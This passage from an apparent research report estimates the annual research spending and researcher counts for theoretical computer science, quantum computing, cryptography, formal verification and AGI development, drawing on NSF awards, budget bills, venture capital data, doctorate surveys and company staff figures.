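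The programme has no published budget line, but the NSF does publish its individual awards. The calculation takes every Algorithmic Foundations award that was running at any point in the year and counts only that year's part of it:

spending in the year = sum of (award amount × months running in that year ÷ months in the award's full term)

For example, a $600,000 award that runs for 48 months from January 2025 comes to $12,500 a month. Fiscal 2025 ended in September, so it includes nine of those months, or $112,500. Fiscal 2026 includes twelve, or $150,000.

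Adding up the awards made in one year is quicker than spreading each award over its term, and it gives the same answer when funding is steady, but not when funding changes. For example, if the programme makes $24 million of four-year awards every October and then makes only $8 million one October, new awards fall by two-thirds. Awards from the three previous years are still running, so annual spending falls only from $24 million to $20 million. The fall in new awards helps predict spending in later years, but the spread-out figure is the right one to compare with a company's annual research spending.

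The award records are easy to miscount. When several universities collaborate, each can receive its own award under a shared title, so the amounts should be added but the project counted once. The NSF pays some grants in yearly instalments, so the amount paid so far understates their full value. A proposal may name two programmes, such as networking and algorithms, so adding the search results for both would count it twice. A grant that the NSF ends early should count only up to its last day.

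The NSF's call for proposals, *Computer and Information Science and Engineering* (2025), provides a check on the sum. It offers up to $280 million a year for 400 to 600 awards across eleven programmes, including Algorithmic Foundations. An equal split would give Algorithmic Foundations about $25 million a year and 36 to 55 new awards.

The call's numbers are most consistent with each other near the lower end of that range. A typical project gets $150,000 to $250,000 a year for three or four years, which comes to between $450,000 and $1 million. Dividing $280 million among 600 awards gives $467,000 each, which would mean that nearly every project was small and short. Dividing it among 400 gives $700,000 each, or $200,000 a year for three and a half years, which are the midpoints of the typical ranges.

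The NSF may not split the money equally, so $25 million is only a working figure until someone adds up the actual awards. It is also consistent with the foundations division's spending. Four of the eleven programmes match that division's work, and four equal shares come to $102 million, or 55% of what it spent on research in 2023. The remaining 45% could cover early-career awards and programmes that several divisions share. Some early-career awards go to theorists, so the sum of awards could reasonably exceed $25 million. A sum above $70 million, a quarter of the whole call, would most likely mean that the search had included other programmes' grants.

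### Theory and AI inside the same agency

In fiscal 2023 the computing directorate spent $344 million on AI. That was a third of its budget, 1.7 times the budget of the whole foundations division, and nearly fourteen times the working figure for Algorithmic Foundations.

Other directorates also fund AI. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* puts the agency's total AI funding at $635.65 million in fiscal 2024. The computing directorate supplied $342.18 million of this, and the directorates for engineering and for mathematical and physical sciences each supplied over $70 million. Even the NSF, which has long funded basic research, gives AI about 25 times as much as algorithms and complexity.

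These figures overlap because the NSF counts AI spending across its divisions. Information and Intelligent Systems, the division closest to AI, had $217.69 million in 2023. Even if it spent all of that on AI, other divisions must have supplied at least $126 million of the $344 million the directorate spent on AI. Some of that may well have come from the foundations division, whose work includes the fairness, correctness and robustness of AI systems. Because of such overlaps, the NSF warns readers not to add its topic totals together.

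A grant for the mathematics of AI can be hard to classify. Suppose a theorist proves how many examples any learning method needs to tell two kinds of image apart. The project fits the NSF's Algorithmic Foundations program well, and the NSF can also accurately report it as AI research.

The overlap matters far more for theory than for AI. If a fifth of the $25 million for Algorithmic Foundations is also labelled AI, removing that $5 million would lower the AI total by less than 1% but the theory total by 20%. It makes sense to count such grants as theory, because the research they fund relies on proof, and to subtract them from AI whenever the two totals are added.

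### Proposed cuts and the budget Congress enacted

The NSF's 2027 request includes $655.23 million for AI, 32% less than the $965.18 million in the agency's plan for 2025 and 3% more than the 2024 figure.

Most other research in the request would fare worse. The NSF's ordinary budget would fall by 55%, from $8.83 billion in 2025 to $3.96 billion, and the computing directorate's by 63%, to $346.27 million. Research funding within the directorate would fall by 68%. If Algorithmic Foundations took the same cut, its funding would fall from $25 million to $8 million a year, enough for about 40 grants of $200,000 a year instead of 125. The NSF expects that it would fund 7% of research proposals across the agency, down from 18%.

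Congress rejected a similar request for fiscal 2026, enacting $8.75 billion for the NSF when the administration had asked for $3.90 billion. The enacted budget was less than 1% below the year before, but theory may still have lost some of its share. In its 2027 request, the NSF gives the enacted 2026 research budget as a single sum and leaves the directorates' amounts to be determined.

The House and Senate differ considerably on the NSF's budget for 2027. O'Toole reports in *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut* that the House bill, which the committee approved by 32 votes to 28 on May 13, 2026, would cut the NSF's budget by 20%, to $7 billion. The University of Washington's *Report for House Commerce-Justice-Science Approps Bill Now Available* puts the agency's main research account at $6.44 billion under the bill, a smaller cut of $736 million, or 10%,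 from the 2026 level.

The smaller percentage is misleading. *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026), from FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, points out that the House seems to move science education into the research account, which hides a larger cut. According to the NSF, research had $7.18 billion in 2026 and education had a separate $0.94 billion. If the $6.44 billion has to cover both, the cut is 21%.

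The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft on November 12, which would give the NSF $8.8 billion, about the same as now, according to the summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. Neither version is law. A stopgap measure signed on September 2 keeps the government running at current levels until December 11, according to Mondaq's *Washington’s New Deadline*. Education Week's *Senate GOP Proposes Steady Education Funding, Setting Up Budget Showdown* (2026) reports that many Democrats would rather settle the 2027 budget after they take control of both chambers in January. The University of Washington also thinks the final bills will probably slip into the new year.

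### Whether AI draws money away from theory

Computing associations have warned that the government's priority areas may draw money away from theory. The worry is reasonable because, when the budget is shrinking, protecting one field means cutting the others by more. Such a shift would also be hard to see from outside. The $280 million call gives a single sum for eleven programmes, so the NSF could move several million dollars out of Algorithmic Foundations without changing any published budget line.

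The 2027 request is the best evidence for the warning. AI's share of the agency's ordinary budget would grow from 11% to 17%, because AI would be cut by less than the average. The NSF requested $655.23 million for AI in both 2026 and 2027, and in the 2026 request it assigned $284.54 million of that to the computing directorate. If the directorate's part is the same in 2027, AI would take 82% of its budget and leave about $62 million for everything else, compared with $692 million in 2023. Some theory would still be funded under the AI label, but researchers working on proofs about sorting or graph colouring would have very little money left to compete for.

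Congress may reject the request again but still favour AI over other fields. COSSA's *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), from an association of social science organisations, finds that the House committee's report repeatedly directs the NSF to prioritise AI, quantum computing and other emerging technologies. If the House's 20% cut applied evenly to every directorate but the NSF spared AI entirely, other fields would lose about 22% across the agency as a whole, where AI is about 11% of spending. In the computing directorate, where AI was a third of spending in 2023, they would lose 30%, so theorists are at greater risk than biologists.

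The record up to 2024 is more reassuring. The computing directorate's AI spending hardly changed between 2023 and 2024 ($344.00 million and $342.18 million), so AI wasn't taking money from the rest of computing that year. In the NSF's request for 2025, most of the planned growth was new money. The directorate was to gain $31.68 million, of which $30 million would go to the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, the same amount that the NSF planned to spend on shared computing for AI researchers. The foundations division was to get 0.3% more than in 2023, which is a small real cut after two years of inflation, but the plan didn't take money from theory to pay for AI.

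The change in 2025 is harder to judge. The agency's AI figure rose by $330 million, or 52%, while the money Congress provided fell slightly. Probably other fields lost a good deal of funding and the NSF also applied the AI label to work it was already funding, but the totals don't show how much each contributed. Relabelling would do theory little harm, since a theorist who adds a paragraph about language models to a proposal on optimisation may still prove the same theorems.

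Repeating the Algorithmic Foundations calculation on the award data for each year since 2020 would show whether the total is falling, and reading the abstracts would show how many of the grants are about machine learning. A falling total would confirm the warning, while a steady total with many more AI abstracts would mean that theorists had changed topics instead. On the evidence so far, displacement is a serious risk in the proposed budgets, but nobody has shown that it has already happened on a large scale.

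### Other funders of theory

The NSF provides 78% of federal support for basic academic computer science, and other agencies provide the rest. If theory follows the same pattern, $25 million from the NSF implies a federal total of about $32 million ($25 million ÷ 0.78).

The best-known private funder is the Simons Foundation, a New York charity that supports mathematics and science. In 2012 it pledged $60 million over ten years to set up the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley. That was $6 million a year, almost a quarter of the working figure for Algorithmic Foundations. The foundation also supports individual theorists, so $10 million a year seems a reasonable rough estimate of private giving in the US.

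The most visible grants in Europe come from the European Research Council, which gives up to €1.5 million to researchers who are starting out and up to €2.5 million to established ones, normally over five years. The council judges theory together with the rest of computer science, so finding theory's share means reading the list of winners. If ten theorists a year won an average of €2 million each, the council would be spending €20 million a year on theory. Ten is a guess, but even that few grants would match the main American programme.

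The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and the German Research Foundation both treat theoretical computer science as a separate subject, so the method used for Algorithmic Foundations also works for their grant records. But British grants pay for part of a professor's time, so adding full salaries to them would count some money twice.

A few large companies, including Microsoft, Google and IBM, also employ theorists, but they don't report how much they spend on them. A hundred theorists at $500,000 each, including overheads, would cost $50 million a year, though the headcount and the cost per theorist are both guesses. Some of these theorists work on machine learning, so their pay may already be counted in the AGI total.

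### Professors' salaries and other costs that grants omit

A typical NSF grant pays a professor for at most two months in the summer. The university pays for the other months of research, which grant records don't include. A company's research spending includes its scientists' full pay, so a fair comparison has to add what universities pay professors for research.

If a professor costs the university $200,000 in pay and benefits for the academic year and spends half that time on research, grant totals leave out $100,000 a year of research spending. The professor's grant is worth about $200,000 a year, so salaries add 50 cents to every dollar of grants.

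Many theorists do research without a grant. The NSF planned to fund only 18% of the research proposals it received in 2025, and a theorist whose proposal fails can carry on with pencil and paper, unlike an experimental physicist. If there are as many active theorists without grants as with them, salaries add a dollar for every dollar of grants. This still leaves out doctoral students who live on teaching wages, for whom there is no obvious figure.

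### An annual total for theory

The main estimate is for the middle boundary, all the foundations of computing. The amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF grants | 25 | 64 | 200 |
| Other federal grants | 7 | 18 | 56 |
| US private foundations | 6 | 10 | 20 |
| US professors' research time | 16 | 82 | 256 |
| Other countries | 27 | 174 | 1,064 |
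| Industrial theory groups | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 106 | 398 | 1,696 |

The low figure for NSF grants counts only Algorithmic Foundations. The central figure adds half an equal share for each of the three other programmes that match the foundations division, to allow for logic, semantics and the theoretical side of quantum computing. The high figure is the division's entire 2023 budget, including hardware design.

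The low estimate adds 50 cents of salary per dollar of federal grants, and the other two add a dollar. In the central estimate, $82 million of federal grants would support about 410 projects at $200,000 a year. The equal amount of salary would pay for half the time of about 820 professors, which seems a believable number for all branches of theory in the US combined.

The figure for other countries is the weakest. It is based on a guess that the rest of the world spends half as much as the US in the low case, the same amount in the central case and twice as much in the high case. The guess accounts for 44% of the total in the central case.

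The same steps give figures for the other two boundaries. Algorithms and complexity alone come to about $200 million a year worldwide, using $25 million of NSF grants and the central assumptions for everything else. The estimate for all academic computer science starts from $787 million, which is the computing directorate's 2023 budget minus $249 million for supercomputers and data systems. Adding other federal agencies brings this to about $1 billion. Doubling it for salaries and again for other countries gives roughly $4 billion, but these multipliers suit theory better than fields that need laboratories and large teams.

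The high total for the middle boundary is very generous. It counts all of the division's software and hardware research as theory, then multiplies that error by nearly eight to allow for other federal grants, salaries and other countries. The central figure of about $0.4 billion could still be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Adding up the Algorithmic Foundations awards would improve the American part of the estimate, and counting theory papers by country would improve the foreign part, which is now a guess.

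## Estimating spending on quantum computing, cryptography and formal verification

Theory may have a small budget because theorems, unlike AGI, don't promise a product. We can test this explanation on quantum computing, cryptography and formal verification (proving mathematically that software meets its specification), which all grew out of theory and now have practical uses. If the prospect of a product is enough to attract funding, each should receive much more than theory's estimated $0.4 billion a year. Only quantum computing does, unless one counts the cost of installing what researchers in the other two fields invent.

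### Venture capital for quantum computing

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. For some problems, a quantum algorithm needs far fewer steps than any known method for an ordinary computer. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor discovered one for factoring large numbers, which would break much of today's encryption.

Discovering the algorithm was cheap, but running it on useful numbers will be expensive because qubits easily lose their state. *Bit by Qubit* (Zabelin and Allaway, 2026), a report for the data company PitchBook, explains that one reliable "logical" qubit may require hundreds or thousands of physical ones. At a thousand physical qubits per logical qubit, an algorithm that uses 1,000 logical qubits needs a million physical qubits.

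Venture capital investors put $3.93 billion into quantum computing in 2025, up from $1.27 billion in 2024. Two companies, PsiQuantum ($1 billion) and Quantinuum ($839 million), raised 47% of the 2025 total. Without them, investment would have risen by 65% instead of tripling. Investors put in another $1.17 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

Other counts are much higher. McKinsey (2026) puts investment in quantum technology start-ups at $12.6 billion in 2025, with 90% going to computing and the rest to sensing and communication. The totals seem to differ mainly because they include different kinds of finance. According to Consulting.us' *Quantum computing reaches commercial turning point, McKinsey report finds*, capital markets supplied 44% of McKinsey's total and private funds 34%. Capital markets presumably means share sales by listed companies, which a venture capital count excludes.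 Private funds supplied $4.3 billion, and if 90% of that went to computing, the result is $3.9 billion, almost exactly the PitchBook figure. This suggests that the two totals are compatible, though the agreement isn't surprising because McKinsey uses PitchBook's data.

SRI's *New data on the growing quantum industry* puts venture capital for the whole quantum industry at $2.6 billion in 2024, twice the PitchBook figure for quantum computing alone.

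The amounts reported for individual investors need even more care, because they probably count the whole of every round that an investor joined. Adding them would then count the same money several times. Fortune (2026) lists BlackRock at $1.7 billion and Nvidia at $1.6 billion. The five leading investors listed by PitchBook add up to about $8.1 billion, out of $11 billion that all investors have put in since 2016, and four of the five have the same total.

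These totals are all funds raised, so none is comparable with a year's research spending on AGI. Averaging the venture capital raised from 2023 to 2025 ($1.00 billion, $1.27 billion and $3.93 billion) gives a rough annual figure for comparison of $2.1 billion.

### Hardware and algorithms

Most of this money pays for machines. Zabelin and Allaway name ten large rounds from 2025. Six have exact amounts and the other four were close to or above $100 million each, so the ten come to about $3.2 billion, or 82% of the year's total. Two of the ten companies, Multiverse Computing and Classiq, mainly make software, and they raised about $300 million, or 9% of the $3.2 billion. Seven others build quantum computers, and Quantum Machines builds the electronics that control them.

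Only part of the software money pays for theory. Classiq, for example, makes compilers, which translate a program into operations that a particular machine can carry out. If a tenth of the software money paid for new algorithms and proofs, theory would receive about 1% of venture spending, or $20 million a year. The tenth is a guess, and hardware companies also employ some theorists. But $20 million is close to the estimated $25 million that the NSF spends on its Algorithmic Foundations programme, so the boom in quantum computing may have done little for complexity theory.

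### Public quantum programmes

The NSF's request for fiscal 2027 includes $231.15 million for quantum information science. That is about a third of its request for AI and nine times the working figure for Algorithmic Foundations. The sum covers quantum computing, sensing and simulation, so it includes laboratory physics as well as algorithms. Because it is an annual amount, it is easier to compare with research spending than most announcements about quantum technology.

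Zabelin and Allaway count $10.2 billion of quantum funding announced by governments in 2025, but $7.4 billion of this was a single multi-year commitment by Japan. Britain's $3.2 billion strategy runs for ten years, so it averages $0.32 billion a year. Estimates of the trend also differ. Zabelin and Allaway find that annual commitments rose steadily to $4.9 billion in 2024, whereas McKinsey's *Quantum technology investment hits a ‘magic moment’* shows a fall from $11.4 billion in 2023 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

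Dividing the larger programmes by their length gives a better annual estimate.

| Source of money | Amount | Period | $ billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital, worldwide | $6.2 billion | 2023–2025 | 2.1 |
| US National Quantum Initiative | $2.5 billion | 2019–2024 | 0.4 |
| European public research | €11 billion | Five years | 2.4 |
| China's five-year plan | $15.3 billion | 2021–2025 | 3.1 |
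| Total | | | 8.0 |

The European figure uses an exchange rate of $1.10 to the euro. US spending could rise slightly, because a bill before Congress would give the Department of Energy $2.5 billion over the five years to 2030, including $875 million for five research centres and $500 million for quantum networks.

The figure for China is the least reliable. A national laboratory in Hefei was supposed to cost up to $10 billion, but confirmed spending on its first phase is closer to $1 billion. If China's plan was exaggerated to the same degree, the plan provided only $0.3 billion a year and the total falls to $5.2 billion. Both totals leave out Japan and the internal research budgets of IBM, Google and Microsoft, but they include public money for sensing and communication. A range of $5 billion to $8 billion a year seems reasonable for research on quantum computing.

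### Cryptography research and the cost of new encryption

Shor's algorithm also created work for cryptographers because it threatens public-key cryptography, which lets two computers that have never been in contact exchange secrets over the internet. No existing quantum computer is known to be powerful enough to break this encryption. But an attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once such a machine exists, so organisations with long-lived secrets have to change their encryption well before then.

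To find replacements, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for new designs in 2016 and received 82. It accepted 69 for study, and researchers around the world spent years trying to break them. Of these, 26 reached the second round and 15 the third, after which the institute chose four, according to the White House Office of Management and Budget's *Report on Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2024). If each of the 69 designs took five researchers a full year at $200,000 per person, designing them all cost $69 million. The staffing figure is a guess, and it excludes the people who tried to break the designs.

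Installing the new methods costs far more than designing them. The official estimate for US federal systems is $7.1 billion in 2024 dollars from 2025 through 2035, or about $0.65 billion a year. That is a hundred times the estimated cost of the designs, and it covers only priority systems, excluding those used for national security. A significant part of the money would go to replacing equipment that can't run the new methods, for instance because the old algorithm is built into a chip.

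OMB describes the $7.1 billion as a rough order of magnitude. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has since found that none of the 24 main agencies had fully worked out its costs, according to MeriTalk's *GAO: Federal Agencies Haven’t Fully Prepared for PQC Transition*. Twenty-one had made assessments that they admitted were not fully accurate, and three had made none. Twenty-two had incomplete lists of the priority systems that need new encryption, which suggests that the $7.1 billion estimate is too low. The findings come from a restricted GAO report of September 2025, so some agencies may have caught up.

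The target date has also moved up from 2035. FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* reports that an executive order of June 2026 requires agencies to change how their most important systems agree on secret keys by the end of 2030, and how they sign data by the end of 2031. If agencies spent the whole $7.1 billion from 2026 to 2031, they would spend an average of about $1.2 billion a year.

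But some of that would be money agencies planned to spend anyway. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), the OMB memorandum that implements the order, tells agencies to combine the migration with cloud upgrades and routine hardware replacement, according to MeriTalk's *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration*. The extra cost of better cryptography may therefore be well below $7.1 billion, even if the total cost is higher.

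Neither figure is comparable with research spending on AGI, because the agencies are installing known methods. Research grants are comparable, but grants for cryptography come from several programmes. If a fifth of the $75 million for the NSF's cybersecurity programme in 2023 and a fifth of the $25 million for Algorithmic Foundations went to cryptography, the total would be $20 million. Adding other federal grants, professors' time and other countries' spending, in the same proportions as for theory, brings it to about $0.1 billion a year. Both shares are guesses, and the estimate leaves out intelligence agencies, which employ many cryptographers but keep their budgets secret.

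### Public programmes for formal verification

Testing can check only some of the inputs a program might receive. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years. A formal proof covers every pair, but experts have to write it and repair it whenever the program changes.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) is trying to reduce that work. Its *PROVERS* programme develops tools that help ordinary software engineers design programs that are easy to prove correct, and that make proofs less laborious to repair. In a 2026 call for proposals, DARPA describes formal methods as its preferred way to make military software resilient. The contracts are small, however. Defense and Munitions' *BAE Systems* reports a $6 million contract for BAE's research arm. If ten teams each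 received that much over four years, PROVERS would cost $15 million a year, though the number of teams and the duration are guesses.

*Safeguarded AI*, a programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has a published budget of £59 million to develop ways for AI systems to model and verify critical software and machinery. Proofs suit this purpose because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. An AI system can search for a proof, and a small program that people trust can check it.

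*Safeguarded AI*, the statement of aims by programme director Ammann, gives the programme's dates as mid-2024 to the end of 2027. Over three and a half years, £59 million is about £17 million a year, or $22 million at $1.30 to the pound. This can be compared with research spending on AGI, since it pays for research and for building experimental tools. Most counts of AI safety spending would also include it, because the programme began as an attempt to provide mathematical safety guarantees for advanced AI.

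The programme also shows that progress in AI can lead funders to move money towards theory and tools. ARIA had set aside £18 million, 31% of the programme's budget, for training AI models to use its verification tools. Frontier models improved faster than expected, so ARIA moved the money to the tools themselves and the mathematics behind them. The sum is tiny compared with a frontier company's budget, but the move was the opposite of the shift that computing associations fear in the US.

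Together, the two programmes spend about $37 million a year. Even if all other research on formal verification cost five times as much, the field would spend only $0.2 billion a year.

### The three fields beside theory and AGI

The amounts below are for 2025, or are annual averages used as estimates for that year.

| Field | Research spending, $ billion | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | 0.04–0.2 | Companies' routine checks on their own products |
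| Cryptography | 0.1 | $0.65 billion a year for new encryption in US federal systems |
| Theoretical computer science | 0.4 | The rest of academic computer science |
| Quantum computing | 5–8 | Money that start-ups raised but have not yet spent |
| AGI | 57.7 | Data centres and chips for later years |

Only quantum computing receives more money than theoretical computer science and less than AGI. Cryptography and formal verification receive less than theory, partly because they are narrower fields, and the theory total already includes some of their research. A fairer comparison is with algorithms and complexity, which receive about $0.2 billion a year, and neither field clearly receives more than that. Cryptography and formal verification have both had practical uses for decades, so practical use isn't enough to attract large research budgets.

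Like AGI researchers, quantum computing researchers also have to build or rent very expensive machines to test their ideas. A cryptographer can test a new design on an ordinary computer, and most of the expense comes later, when other people install it.

AGI still receives at least seven times as much as quantum computing, and one likely reason is that its developers already have large sales. But investors in quantum computing seem just as willing to spend ahead of revenue, so AGI is exceptional more for the size of its budget than for its ratio of spending to revenue. McKinsey estimates that quantum computing companies earned just over $1 billion in 2025, so venture capital alone supplied about $2 for every dollar of sales. OpenAI and Anthropic earned $17.7 billion and spent $25.1 billion on research, or about $1.40 for every dollar of sales. The quantum figure includes spending other than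 research, but it leaves out the money that listed companies raised by selling shares.

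## Counting researchers in each field

AGI development costs far more than theoretical computer science, but the number of people working on it may not be much larger, because much of the money buys computing and companies pay better than universities. Comparing the workforces therefore requires a count of researchers, usually drawn from company staff lists, university records of doctorates and faculty posts, and author lists on conference papers. Staff lists include salespeople and lawyers, doctorate records leave out people who learned on the job, and papers leave out researchers whose employers keep their results secret.

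The count should be in full-time equivalents (FTE) so that it can be compared with annual spending. Two professors who each spend half their time on research would count as one person.

### Staff totals at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to the company's prospectus, as reported in International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. If staff grew at a constant rate, the increase was 8.6% a month, and a three-month-old count would be 22% too low.

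Unofficial counts differ by more than that. Palazzolo's organisation chart for The Information, *Anthropic*, put the staff at around 3,000 in May 2026. *How many employees does Anthropic have?*, by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, put it at 4,747 in June. If staff numbers grew smoothly between the two prospectus figures, they were about 3,700 in mid-May and 4,100 at the end of June, so the chart looks too low and Revelio's count too high. The chart may have been out of date. Workforce-data companies usually rely on online profiles, which can include contractors and people who have left.

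OpenAI has no public prospectus to check headcounts against. Palazzolo and Muppidi, in *OpenAI*, reported roughly 4,000 employees in January 2026. Fortune (2026), citing a Financial Times report based on two unnamed people, said the company had about 4,500 by March and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. If OpenAI kept to that plan, it had about 6,600 employees at the end of September.

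Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are harder to count, because Alphabet and Meta report staff for the whole group.

### How many employees do research

Total staff is a poor measure of research staff, and is becoming a worse one. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) sorts the jobs that OpenAI, Anthropic and other frontier companies were advertising in early March 2026. Over the previous year, sales and related roles had risen from 18% to 28% of openings at OpenAI and from 17% to 31% at Anthropic. Research made up only 7% of openings at OpenAI and 12% at Anthropic. OpenAI's 21 openings in chip development were 3% of its total, so it had about 700 openings, roughly 50 of them in research and 200 in sales and related roles.

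Denain and Hutcheson warn that one job advertisement may lead to one hire, ten or none. But suppose that a third of OpenAI's 4,500 employees in March did research, and that the 3,500 people it planned to add had the same mix of roles as its openings. OpenAI would then gain 245 researchers. Its total staff would grow by 78% and its research staff by 16%, so using total staff to track research staff would overstate their growth almost fivefold.

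Job titles don't reliably identify researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic are hiring "forward deployed engineers" and similar specialists who help customers install AI. These roles rose from 11% to 17% of openings at OpenAI and from 5% to 11% at Anthropic. Denain and Hutcheson rightly class them with sales, though they look like engineering jobs on a staff list. xAI had 27 openings for people to work on human data, such as labelling examples for training. The other companies mostly buy that labour from outside, so it would be counted in xAI's staff total but not in theirs.

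Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of Anthropic's employees in a year, according to a company report that Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* summarises. These figures are upper limits on the share of researchers, because technical staff include software engineers who work on products. The whole company tripled in size in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, so the number of technical staff grew about 2.75-fold.

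The research share of job openings is a reasonable lower limit for the research share of staff, because both companies began as research laboratories and hired their large sales teams later. One-third of staff seems a sensible central guess if it includes the engineers who build training systems. Assuming smooth growth, Anthropic had about 2,500 employees at the end of 2025. For OpenAI, the January figure of 4,000 is close enough.

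| | All staff | Researchers, low | Researchers, central | Researchers, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4,000 | 280 (7%) | 1,350 (about a third) | 2,240 (56%) |
| Anthropic | 2,500 | 300 (12%) | 850 (about a third) | 1,400 (56%) |
| Total | 6,500 | 580 | 2,200 | 3,640 |

The high figure for OpenAI borrows Anthropic's 56%, since OpenAI has not published its own.

### New doctorates and faculty posts

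University records cover theorists much better than company staff lists do. The main source is the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, an annual survey of computing departments in the US and Canada. The departments that responded awarded 2,198 doctorates in the 2024–25 academic year, with the largest share in AI and machine learning. That share was 28% in an earlier year of the survey, according to Inside Higher Ed, and 28% of the latest total would be about 615 doctorates.

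The five largest specialities that year were AI, followed by human-computer interaction, security, software engineering, and robotics and vision. Theory was not among them. Each of the other four had at least as many doctorates as theory, so theory had at most a fifth of the 72% of doctorates outside AI, or 14.4%. That would be about 317 of the latest doctorates, half as many as AI. The true number is probably much lower, because the 72% also includes databases, networks, graphics and several other specialities. If theory and algorithms had 6%, which is a guess, they accounted for about 130 doctorates, and AI for almost five times as many.

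Across all specialities, 62% of US doctoral graduates whose departments knew their jobs went to industry, 32% to academia and 3% to government, according to the Computing Research Association. The departments did not know what had happened to another 578 graduates, more than a quarter of the total. If the 615 AI graduates followed the overall percentages, about 380 went to industry and 200 to academia, but AI graduates probably choose industry more often than theorists do.

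Among departments that reported every year, industry's share fell from 63% in 2022 to 55% in 2024, then rose to 61% in 2025, so there has been no steady shift from universities to companies.

Doctorates measure how many people enter a field, with a long delay. The record number of computer science doctorates in 2025 reflects the large classes that departments admitted in 2020–2022, and new doctoral enrolment in computer science fell by 15% in 2025. The survey also misses some departments. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) puts the survey's average response rate at 73% of US institutions, compared with more than 90% of graduates for the Survey of Earned Doctorates. The true total would be about 3,000 if the missing departments were as large as the others, but they are probably smaller.

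The larger bias for AGI is that companies hire many people without doctorates. Anthropic alone added about 4,400 employees in 21 months, while only 935 new doctoral graduates from all the US departments in the survey are known to have gone into industry in a year.

Faculty posts are a better guide to the number of established theorists, but the survey does not divide them by speciality, so an exact count would mean going through department websites. The survey can still be used to check the theory budget. The median department awards about 0.45 doctorates a year for each tenure-track post, so 2,198 doctorates imply roughly 4,900 posts. The central budget estimate assumed about 820 American professors in all branches of theory, or 17% of those posts. That seems high for a field with perhaps 6% of doctorates. Theorists probably supervise fewer students, and the 820 include people who study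 cryptography, semantics and quantum computing, but the budget may still be somewhat too high.

The number of posts is also falling. Among departments that reported every year, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6% in 2025, associate professors by 1.1% and full professors by 5.4%.

### Papers and authors at the main conferences

Researchers in both fields publish much of their best work at conferences. The main ones are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR for machine learning, and STOC, FOCS and SODA for theory. The three machine-learning conferences accepted about 12,000 papers for their main programmes in 2025 and the three theory conferences about 600, a ratio of 20 to 1. If the theory figure is off by 100 in either direction, the ratio is between 17 and 24.

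Counting distinct people takes more work, since an author with four papers appears four times:

distinct authors = papers × authors per paper ÷ papers per author

If machine-learning papers average 5.5 authors, theory papers average 3.3, and authors in both fields average 1.6 papers a year at these conferences, there are about 41,000 machine-learning authors and 1,240 theory authors, or 33 to 1. These averages are guesses. A proper count could use the DBLP bibliography, which distinguishes authors who share a name.

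The ratio for authors is higher than the ratio for papers only because machine-learning papers have longer author lists. A student who ran one experiment for a paper counts as much as the person who spent a year on it. Crediting each author with an equal share of the paper brings the ratio back to 20 to 1. This method still counts fifty pages of proofs the same as a short report on an experiment.

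A more serious problem is that most machine-learning authors aren't AGI researchers. Many work in universities or on applications such as medical imaging, while frontier companies publish little about how they train their best models. The count of 41,000 authors therefore fits the broadest definition of AI, and dividing company research budgets by that count would be a mistake.

### People who publish in both fields

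Many theorists also write about machine learning, and counting them fully in both fields would inflate the total. A simple solution is to divide each person according to their papers:

theory weight = theory papers ÷ (theory papers + machine-learning papers)

Weighted by papers, someone with one paper at STOC and three at NeurIPS counts as a quarter of a theorist and three-quarters of a machine-learning researcher. The choice of counting method mostly affects the theory count. If 300 of the 1,240 theory authors also publish at machine-learning conferences, excluding them would cut the theory count by 24% and the machine-learning count by less than 1%. If those 300 split their papers evenly between the two fields, weighting gives 1,090 theorists.

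Sorting by conference still misplaces some papers, because NeurIPS accepts papers that consist mainly of proofs about learning algorithms. Reading a random sample would show roughly how many. If 10 papers in a sample of 200 were mainly proofs, that would suggest 600 theory papers at the machine-learning conferences, as many as at STOC, FOCS and SODA combined. The true number could be anywhere from about 300 to 1,100, but theory could be twice as large as a count of papers at its own conferences would suggest.

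Counting researchers by employer gives a better estimate of spending per researcher than counting them by topic, because the AGI spending total already includes the pay of theorists at frontier companies.

### Spending per researcher

OpenAI and Anthropic spent an estimated $25.1 billion on research in 2025. With 2,200 researchers, that is $11.4 million per researcher. The high staff count gives $6.9 million, and the low count gives $43 million. All three figures are slightly too low, because both companies had fewer researchers earlier in the year than at the end of it.

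The prospectus suggests Anthropic's part of the $25.1 billion is also too low. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives revenue of $4.59 billion and an operating loss of $8.06 billion for 2025, so total costs were $12.65 billion. Subtracting the $7.3 billion computing bill leaves $5.35 billion for staff and everything else, almost twice the $2.9 billion in the earlier press figures. Counting half of it as research, as before, would raise Anthropic's research spending from $5.9 billion to $7.1 billion and the total for all frontier companies from $57.7 billion to about $61 billion, a change well within the margin of error.

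If the other companies spend as much per researcher as these two, the $57.7 billion total implies about 5,000 AGI researchers, with a range of 1,300 to 8,400. This estimate is weak evidence about DeepMind, which may well have more researchers per chip.

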